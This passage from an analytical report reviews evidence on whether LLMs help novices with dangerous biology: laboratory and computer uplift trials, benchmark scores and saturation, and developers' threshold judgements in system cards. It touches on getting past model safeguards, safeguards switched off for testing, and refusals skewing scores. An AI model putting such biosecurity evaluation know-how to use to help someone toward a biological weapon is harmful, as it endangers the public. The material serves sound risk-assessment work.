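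The result is therefore an average over a changing set of models, weighted by which ones novices chose to use. GPT-5 became available only after participants had spent most of their time in the laboratory, so the result is not a finding about GPT-5, and the trial could easily have missed it if GPT-5 were much more helpful than the earlier models.

The amount of use varied just as much. Some participants hardly used the LLMs, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph would be a natural way to ask what was wrong with a sample. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so this is another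 null result that leaves room for a substantial effect.

### Limits that the laboratory researchers state

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and it simplified some tasks, especially molecular cloning. Participants did the tasks separately and never combined them into one process. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the participants who finished could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project by themselves.

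Other features may have made LLMs look less useful than they could be. Participants had four hours of training in LLM use, which may not be enough to use a model to its full ability. They used general-purpose chatbots, although developers were already releasing systems specialised for biology that make fewer errors in designing procedures. The researchers also expect novices to get better at using LLMs. They state that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", or of what LLMs could do with additional tools built around them. A worst-case estimate would require testing the best available model, trained or equipped for the task, with people who had practised using it.

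Comparisons between single tasks are also limited because participants chose what to work on, some tasks opened only after they had completed others, and the RNA task opened more than halfway through the trial. A difference on one task could therefore reflect how people spent their time as well as what the LLMs could do. This is less of a problem for cell culture, which opened early, than for virus production, which participants could attempt only after working on cell culture.

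Four of the 76 people in the internet group also reported occasional use of AI, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

### Biology problems at a computer

Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with LLMs for some questions and without them for others. Another 47 participants, who had science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks. Each of them usually did one task, either with LLMs or without.

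Participants had up to an hour and a half for most questions, four to six hours for harder ones and 13 hours for the longest task. They could use several models, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and 11 percent of participants used it.

Novices with LLMs scored higher than novices with the internet alone on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, those with LLMs averaged 27.7 percent and those with the internet alone averaged 5.1 percent. On a similar test about human pathogens, the averages were 41.3 and 10.4 percent.

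The novices with LLMs also beat experts without LLMs on three of the four sets that had expert scores. That comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It shows only that a novice with an LLM and plenty of time can match a hurried expert on written questions.

The study has weaknesses that may limit how far its result generalizes. Ten people wrote all of the nearly 400 answers to the written questions, so much of the result depends on how those ten used LLMs. Some participants had experience in testing LLMs or writing prompts. A few found questions from two of the sets posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those sets. Most people answering the written questions were hourly staff with no reward for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist when they had only a search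 engine.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of LLM users gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the models' safeguards. This figure comes from automated coding of participants' written comments, so it may include people who had difficulty but did not mention it. The coding also looks unreliable, since it recorded LLM refusals for 22 percent of the people working without LLMs.

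### Why "4.16 times more accurate" is misleading

According to the abstract, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The body of the paper gives that interval for an odds ratio and reports that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, which is an increase of roughly 3.4 times.

The figures are consistent because odds and percentages are different scales. At 5 percent accuracy, the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18 percent. From the same starting point, the ends of the interval give accuracies of about 12 and 27 percent.

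The gap between the two measures grows with the starting rate. For a group that already got half its answers right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise from 50 to about 81 percent, which is only 1.6 times as many correct answers. Nobody could be 4.16 times as accurate as a person who is right half the time. A conclusion should therefore give both percentages, or at least call the figure an odds ratio. With its conditions, the finding becomes:

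Novices working on biology problems at a computer were more accurate when they used LLMs available in the first half of 2025 than when they used the internet alone. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and the odds of a correct answer were about 4.2 times as high (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models had their safeguards in place. Participants had up to 13 hours per task, and some had experience testing LLMs.

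### What separates the two results

| Condition | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of June to August 2025, without safety classifiers | Many of the same models and some older ones, with safeguards |
| Elicitation | Four hours of training | Encouragement to use LLMs; some users had experience in testing them |
| Users | 153 novices, half from biological fields | 10 novices, mostly from non-science fields, and 47 with technical backgrounds |
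| Task stage | Physical laboratory work | Written questions and computer tasks |
| Comparison | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main outcome | Completing all three core tasks | Getting answers right |

The choice of models cannot explain why LLMs helped more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. The laboratory participants had newer models by the end and no safety classifiers, which should, if anything, have given them an advantage.

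Low statistical power doesn't fully explain the difference between the trials either, because the benefit of LLMs was almost certainly smaller in the laboratory than on the computer tasks. If LLMs had multiplied the odds of completing the laboratory tasks by 4.16, about 23 percent of the LLM group would have finished, but only 5.2 percent did. A trial of that size would have detected such an effect more than 80 percent of the time.

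The most plausible reason is the difference between the tasks. In the computer study, participants received questions already written in technical language with all the relevant details. A novice could pass these to an LLM, and about 80 percent of LLM users asked for direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, a novice had to notice that something had gone wrong, work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. In its summary of the computer study, Scale Labs notes that participants' knowledge "would still need to be translated into real-world action".

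Two observations support this explanation. First, LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, LLMs alone scored 49 percent and novices with LLMs scored 25 percent, so novices got less from the models than the models could provide, even when they were given the question. They probably get even less when they have to write the question themselves. Second, both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them, which is hard to learn from text.

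The measured benefit of LLMs also depends on what the comparison group has to work with. In the longest computer task, on virology, the researchers gave all participants the key scientific paper. Novices with LLMs scored 53 percent, and those without scored 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, LLMs helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source. But only about 15 people did the virology task, and the researchers left a required part out of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence that LLMs did not help.

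The two studies' users differed in ways that could push the results in either direction. The computer study included people with experience in testing LLMs, while the laboratory study had more people with some background in biology. Neither tested experts with LLMs. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more for the gravest risks and will come first. One reason to take this argument seriously is that biologists with PhDs gained more on average than students in OpenAI's 2024 experiment.

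### The effect of the outcome measure

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted success. Many questions in the computer study asked participants to mark every true statement in a list of four to ten, and an answer counted as correct only if all the marks were right. Someone guessing at random on a list of four would be right about 6 percent of the time. Novices without LLMs averaged 5.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, little better than guessing, so a moderate gain produces a large ratio.

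Cell culture had the opposite starting point, since more than half of the internet group succeeded. The two results look very different as ratios and very similar as differences:

| Result | Without LLMs | With LLMs | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks overall | about 5% | about 17% | 12 points | 3.4 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points | 1.25 |

Relative and absolute increases are both valid measures, and which one is more useful depends on the danger. A rise from 5 to 17 percent more than triples the number of successes among the same number of attempts, which matters if one success could cause a catastrophe. A rise from 55 to 69 percent adds about as many successes but is less alarming as a proportion, because most of the people who succeeded would have done so anyway. A reader who sees only "4.16 times" and "no significant difference" cannot tell how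 much of the contrast comes from the starting rates.

### What the task stage does not explain

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both papers, suggests that AI is removing the "cognitive bottlenecks" to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. That description fits the overall results but not the details of the laboratory trial. The LLM group's clearest benefit was in cell culture, which depends heavily on manual skill, and it did slightly worse in molecular cloning, which involves substantial planning much like that in the computer tasks.

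Records of that task show that LLM users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. The models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and also concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier.

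Hong and colleagues offer a related explanation, that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise wrong answers or ask good follow-up questions. This may well have happened in the laboratory, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the novices in the computer study had little biology training and still gained a great deal. Neither trial included a laboratory group with an expert writing the prompts. Without one, the trials cannot distinguish the effects of bad advice from those of bad questions, or show how much the models could have contributed with better questions.

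Neither trial covers a case described in *From Protocol to Pipette*, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice would avoid most of the manual difficulties in the Active Site trial, so the computer study may be the better guide to what they could achieve. But the molecular cloning result suggests that the design could be wrong.

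## Repeating the tests on newer models

Human trials are slow, and models change while the trials run. According to METR, the Active Site trial took a four-person team's full attention for over a year. Testing a new model on a fixed set of problems is much faster. In April 2026, SecureBio had one week of access to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ran it through four written biology tests and two sets of computer tasks in that time.

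Such tests can keep up with new models, but they update only part of an uplift finding. They put new models in place of M in the fill-in sentence, but they involve no users, laboratory or comparison arm. Their results can therefore be a reason to stop relying on an old null result, but they can't set a new upper limit on uplift, because the tests don't measure people's performance.

### Where the laboratory participants went wrong

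The best example of an easy update concerns molecular cloning, the core task on which LLM users did slightly worse than the internet group. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, choose a method for joining them, and then join them at the bench. A person can make both choices at a computer, so an LLM ought to help with them.

Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested materials as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21 percent) succeeded, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. They recounted from the participants' laboratory notebooks, using each person's last attempt.

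| Stage reached | LLM users | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to LLMs | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 used a combination that could not have worked, and 17 failed with a workable design. Of the 29 people with a workable design, 41 percent succeeded, about twice the rate the original coding implied. Because the group is small, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 26 to 59 percent.

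Rodriguez and colleagues say that success in the laboratory "could be as high as 41%". They are right to hedge, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful in their lab work. If so, many of the others would have failed even with a correct design.

As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable design and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 LLM users would have completed the task. That is 32 percent, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. This uplift would be substantial, though it is probably an overestimate for the reason just given. Even an uplift this large would be statistically significant in only about half of trials of the same size, using the usual two-sided test.

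The recount in the table covers only the LLM group. It largely explains why so many LLM users failed, but explaining why they did no better than the internet group would require the same count for people who chose their DNA without a model.

### Better advice from 2026 models

The chat transcripts show that the LLMs often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues compared mid-2025 models with 2026 ones and found that the newer models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes. In their illustrated example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA and method, and a 2026 model gets both right.

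The older models also handled badly written prompts much worse than the newer ones. This may matter as much as their mistakes, because Hong and colleagues had suggested that novices did not know enough to ask good questions. Users need to know less if a model can work with a poor question, so the same four hours of training might now help novices more.

Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes a further conclusion from the reanalysis, that the trial's models gave less help than a current text-based model could have. This supports the limited claim that one cause of the null result, bad advice on a choice made at a desk, has weakened. The trial's result for mid-2025 models still stands, but the recount contradicts a common interpretation of it, that the participants knew what to do and lacked only the manual skill to do it.

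These results do not show that novices would now succeed. Seventeen people had a workable design and still failed at cloning, which was only one of three core tasks. Researchers can also give a new model the question that a novice asked in 2025, but the novice's next question would have depended on the new answer. Only a new trial can show whether people would notice good advice, follow it and recover when something went wrong.

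Newer models are also far from reliable at cloning as a whole. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can produce a complete experimental plan that would work. The best system tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent overall and passed 27.0 percent of the time on tasks that required developing a protocol. It failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 protocol tasks.

Those 14 tasks are more informative than the average. If Astra had a 27 percent chance on every attempt at every task, ten attempts would solve about 48 of the 50. It solved 36, so some kinds of task must be much harder for it than others, and trying again does not reliably work. A novice with ten plans would also need a way to tell which one was right. *BenchBench-Cloning* finds that many of the failures are near misses, with an error that an experienced molecular biologist would catch in a routine check, and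 that the failures rarely come from missing basic knowledge.

These results are compatible with those of Rodriguez and colleagues, because a model can become good at one step, choosing DNA from a short list, and still make a mistake that ruins a full plan. The laboratory trial falls between the two cases because its participants needed every step to work but had eight weeks to fail, ask again and start over, whereas a benchmark scores a plan as submitted.

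### How hard the bench work is

If models now give better advice, the outcome of a new trial would depend more on the work that people do by hand. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue with four colleagues that this work is easier to learn than security experts tend to assume. "Tacit knowledge" means know-how that is hard to put into words. They divide it by how long it takes to acquire:

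| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

On this view, an eight-week trial is long enough for people to learn the manual techniques, but not to develop expert judgement. That fits the 41 percent figure fairly well. The quality of a model's advice would also matter more, because a novice cannot acquire judgement quickly.

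SecureBio's scientists based the time estimates on about 60 years of combined experience, not on an experiment. One of their arguments is that thousands of students learn laboratory skills every year, including high-schoolers who enter an international competition in engineering biology. But most students have teachers, while the trial's participants worked alone. The article doesn't independently support the reanalysis, because both come from SecureBio and share an author, Nelly Mak.

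### Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test

A reanalysis this detailed requires notebooks and transcripts from a past trial, which few studies have. For most findings, the available updates are benchmark scores. The best-known benchmark in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published in 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory and asks which explanations or changes are correct.

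*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post announcing the test, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test. The table adds SecureBio's own result for GPT-5.5 and later scores collected by a third-party site, TakeoverBench, in *Biological weapons development*.

| Model | Release or test date | VCT score |
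|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% |

The best score rose by about 8 points in the year after o3. The table also shows that two of the Claude models released after o3 scored below it, so a later release date does not guarantee a higher score.

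Small differences between sources are hard to interpret. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives a range of 55 to 61 percent for the latest models working alone, but the highest score SecureBio had measured on the full test by April 2026 was 52.0 percent. Different settings or a different selection of questions could explain the gap. For example, the full test includes images, and SecureBio reports scores for the text-only questions separately. Anyone who uses the VCT to track change should compare scores from the same version of the test, run the same way.

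Refusals can distort scores even more. On a related SecureBio test about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 percent and refused almost no questions, because OpenAI had switched off its external content filter for the assessment. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 percent of the questions but did better on those it answered. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of a test and gets 70 percent of the rest right. Its score is 7 percent if refusals count as wrong answers and 70 percent if they are excluded. The lower score is a poor measure of what the model knows, and the higher one may come from unusually easy questions.

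The VCT also leaves out much of what made the laboratory trial difficult. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's tests, Cai (2025) explains that the VCT supplies the necessary information and measures only a single exchange. Novices in the laboratory had to supply that information themselves. Even the novices Zhang and colleagues tested on the VCT questions scored well below the best models working alone.

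A rise from 44 to 52 percent is evidence that models have become better at troubleshooting, but it is unknown how much a novice would benefit from that improvement. The comparison with experts doesn't settle the question, because experts who score 22.1 percent on the test can grow viruses, which a model that scores 52 percent cannot physically do.

### When a test stops registering progress

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology had saturated quickly. Models scored below human experts on most of them in early 2023 and later approached perfect scores. The VCT was an exception. By December 2025, Cai was calling many biology tests "pretty much saturated".

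Tests of practical computer work can saturate too. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that two models scored perfectly in every run when asked to program a laboratory robot, and that a third did so on a DNA design task. Next year's model could hardly score higher on those tasks, however capable it was.

If a newer model scores the same as its predecessor on a test where both could have scored much higher, that is some reason to think the old finding still applies. Matching scores of 98 percent are no such reason, because a saturated test can't show whether the newer model is more capable.

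A model can also outscore every human expert on a test before it can answer all the questions. In 2025, o3 beat 94 percent of the virologists who took the VCT. GPT-5.5 beat all of them, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before in SecureBio's testing. The percentile cannot rise any further, even though nearly half the questions remain unsolved, so the raw score is now the more useful figure.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, looked at individual tasks instead of overall scores. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

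> P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. Take two models with abilities of 3 and 4, and set a to 1. On an easy question with a difficulty of 0, their chances of a correct answer are 95 and 98 percent, so the question barely separates them. On a question with a difficulty of 3.5, their chances are 38 and 62 percent. A question reveals most about a model that has roughly an even chance of getting it right.

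Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in current biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Some tasks still distinguish between models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to be relevant to real-world risk. An average over the whole test can hide these gains. For example, if every model answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an older model solves 4 of the other 20 while a newer one solves 12, the overall score rises only from 84 to 92 percent, even though the newer model solved three times as many of those 20 questions.

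The statistics cannot confirm whether those hard tasks matter for a real attack. Item response theory can identify the questions that separate two models, but a question might be difficult because it is obscure.

Test designers respond to saturation by writing harder tests. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to a widely used biology benchmark, includes tasks that require a complete cloning plan. For another set of questions, experts put an error into a laboratory procedure, and the model has to work out which error would cause a given bad result. Harder tests make progress measurable again, but a 2025 model's score on the old test cannot be compared with a 2026 model's score on the new one. Someone has to run the older model on the new test, which is possible only if the developer has kept that model available.

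### Age in months and age in capability

How much models have changed since an AI finding was made matters more than the finding's age in months, which is what people usually give. The Epoch Capabilities Index can roughly express that change. Epoch AI calculates it by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167.

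| Interval | Months | Index points | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 24 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 17 | 1.3 |

GPT-5 was the highest-profile new model in the laboratory trial. Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher on the index. That is about 70 percent of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in less than half the time. A year-old finding was therefore more out of date in 2026 than it typically was between 2023 and 2025. The gap between Astra and the models used in the trial is probably larger than 17 points, because participants did most of their work with models older than GPT-5.

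By the same calculation, the model used in OpenAI's test of information gathering is about 41 points behind Astra. The calculation is impossible for RAND's planning exercise because Mouton and colleagues did not name the models they used.

A general index is nevertheless a weak proxy for ability in biology, because a model can gain many points in areas such as mathematics and programming without getting better at virology. Biology scores also do not always rise from one model to the next. On SecureBio's test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent. The older GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16 percent of the test and scored 63.2 percent on the rest. If its refusals counted as wrong answers, the two models would be roughly level.

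Even within biology, ability varies widely from task to task. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models that could browse the web and run specialised biology software. Many scored close to 80 percent when asked which program performs a given function. All seven did worse when the question was part of a realistic design problem, even after the researchers allowed for refusals. When the models ran the software themselves, their reliability depended on the protein. Adding biological detail to the prompt helped in some cases, but in one case many models appeared to do worse with it. No single score for biology, let alone for general ability, would predict these results.

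The index also tests models on their own, without people using them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a newer OpenAI model that gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks (work with both beneficial and harmful applications), but still needed human input because of its limited judgement. SecureBio's own specialists made that assessment without a comparison arm. If they are right, the same 17 points could mean more help for a trained biologist, who can supply the missing judgement, than for a novice.

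For these reasons, the index is better for deciding when to recheck a finding than for deciding what the new finding should be. A 17-point jump is a good reason to check whether the laboratory trial still applies. The check should use problems as close as possible to the ones that stopped the participants, such as choosing the DNA. Once new models choose correctly every time, that test will be saturated too, and researchers will need to test the steps where the 17 people with workable designs went wrong.

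## Developers' judgements at the release of a model

An AI company with a new model ready cannot wait a year for a laboratory trial, so it uses benchmark scores, sessions with experts and perhaps a small uplift trial to decide how heavily to guard the model. Large developers prepare for this decision by writing thresholds into their safety policies. Each threshold describes a dangerous kind of help, and the policy sets out the protections required for a model that can give it. The developer publishes its judgement in a system card, a report on the model's testing released with the model.

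A rule-out determination is a developer's judgement that a model falls short of a threshold. On that basis, the developer releases the model without the protections that go with that threshold.

### The thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. OpenAI similarly distinguishes "High", which means giving novices meaningful help in making known threats, from "Critical", which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

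None of these definitions gives a numerical threshold, so evaluators have to decide what result would count as "significant" or "meaningful". For High, OpenAI does specify a baseline. It measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common, so the standard doesn't rise as AI spreads into search engines.

### What each verdict commits a developer to

| Verdict | Claim about the model's ability | Commitment |
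|---|---|---|
| Does not reach the threshold | The ability is below it | No extra protections until a later test changes the verdict |
| Cannot rule out reaching the threshold | The evidence does not show that the ability is below it | Stronger protections, under Anthropic's 2025 policy |
| Treated as reaching the threshold, as a precaution | None | Stronger protections |

Only the judgement that a model "does not reach" a threshold makes a claim about ability that a later test could contradict. That judgement may no longer hold if someone improves the same model's performance with new tools or further training, so it needs an upper limit on the model's ability and a plan for retesting. A precautionary judgement can remain sound without either. It depends on the protections working, so readers need to know what those protections are and how well they have worked.

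### The trial behind Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which combine tighter security against theft of the model with filters against weapons-related requests. The relevant threshold was then called CBRN-3 and was close to today's CB-1, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports tests that included expert red-teaming, virology questions and an uplift trial. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 uplift for Opus 4.

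In the trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The internet group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group about 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of five times or more a significant additional risk.

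Anthropic was sensible not to rule out the threshold for Claude Opus 4, because the uplift of 2.53 was only slightly below 2.8 and was an estimate from a small trial. A rule-out requires the upper limit of the estimate to be below 2.8. If the internet group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the same score with Opus 4 would have given an uplift of 2.8. Participants with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of about 1.7, and Anthropic did rule out the threshold for that model.

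The upper reference point is harder to defend. If 100 percent was the maximum score, a group that averaged 25 percent without a model could improve at most fourfold with one. No model, however dangerous, could have produced a fivefold uplift in that trial. Anthropic also published little about how it arrived at either number. With its conditions, the finding reads:

When given up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, people using Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet (*upper limit not stated*).

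Anthropic said that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The purpose of retesting was to find out whether the company could relax those protections.

### OpenAI's precaution

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it judged o3 to be below High. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach.

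The two companies adopted similar protections for different reasons. Anthropic tried to show that its model was below the threshold and failed. OpenAI did not claim that its model was on either side of the threshold, so its verdict puts no upper limit on the model's capability. That verdict also covers a product that includes tools, so it would not automatically apply to the same model without web browsing or with better tools.

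Such a precaution is easy to maintain, because the developer can apply it to more capable successors too. It also weakens the incentive to find out whether the model really crosses the threshold. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, sixteen months after Opus 4, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether *any* model provides significant uplift in making known weapons. Anthropic's treatment of its models as CB-1 is therefore weak evidence that novices can make weapons with them.

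### From known weapons to new ones

As Anthropic stopped trying to rule out the lower threshold, the higher one became the place where it still made rule-out determinations.

| Model | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Cannot rule out | Ruled out |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Likely reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, "a much less clear judgment" |
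| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |

In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic added that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic still did not conclude that the model had reached CB-2, partly because of how it defines that threshold.

The definition had recently changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a service that tracks company policies, describes the old version as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. This seems harder to meet, since a model can help a team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A verdict of "not reached" under one version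 does not carry over to the other, so a reader who compares verdicts over time has to check which version each one used.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic ran its evaluations on the underlying model, without the safeguards it adds to its products. Experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 still had several of the disqualifying weaknesses found in Mythos 5.1.

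The developer rules out CB-2 by listing the model's weaknesses, without measuring an upper limit on its capabilities. This argument fails if the weaknesses disappear or a team can work around them. The model's unnoticed errors are good evidence against CB-2, since a team that uses the model to replace a missing specialist would struggle to catch them. The model's weak ideas are less reassuring, because a team might have good ideas of its own.

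### Verdicts that depend on other verdicts

Anthropic judged its next models by comparing them with Claude Opus 5.5. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released the same month, did not reach CB-2 because its abilities in this area were well below those of Opus 5.5. In October it reasoned the same way about the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, which it tested only with automated tests, without human participants. Each inference is reasonable. But if someone later finds that Opus 5.5 was over the threshold, the stated argument for the other two models will also fail, without any new tests of those models.

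*Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post on an earlier card, described the same pattern. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as reaching the same thresholds as its Mythos models and no others. Mowshowitz accepted this logic provided that a lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. They might, because a cheaper model lets a user make more attempts for the same money, and a test that gives every model the same number of attempts would not detect this.

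Developers' judgements therefore depend mostly on the tests of the leading model. MCNAIR, which reviewed the CB-2 judgement for Mythos 5.1, noted that the judgement relied on tests that take a lot of human work. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. Tests with experts are probably better than automated ones at measuring whether a model can replace an expert, but they are slow to repeat. A developer is therefore less likely to run them again on an old model when tools or methods improve.

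### The newest card and the missing number

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and again judged that CB-2 was out of reach. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes results from two exercises in which participants worked on a research problem with the model. In the exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In the exercise on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same.

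Graders estimated that reports made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Opus 5.5. The estimated saving rose by nearly 80 percent between two models released about seven weeks apart. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still overrated how original its ideas were. The newer model therefore looks much more helpful for saving time, but about as limited as before in producing a plan that would work.

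These figures are weaker evidence than a trial's would be, because graders and participants guessed how the work would have gone without the model, and no comparison group did the work without it. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict but asks how high a number would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, a reader can't tell whether 15 days is close. RAND left the same gap in 2024, when it could not say how far the models it tested were from being useful. Anthropic had done better in 2025, when it gave reference points of 2.8 and 5. These were crude, but they let outsiders see that Opus 4 was close to the threshold.

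Anthropic's current policy commits the company to revisiting its conclusions. *Section 2*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a change in February 2026 from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall assessments of risk. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and if a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must discuss how that model affects the previous report. This ties reassessment to new releases, so a better way of using an existing model would not trigger it.

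### The model and the product

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for approved organisations, mostly in security and the life sciences. Since the two have the same abilities, one CB-2 verdict covers both. Anthropic's statement that the risk from known weapons is "low but not negligible" assumes the safeguards are in place, so it is a claim about the products rather than the model's abilities alone.

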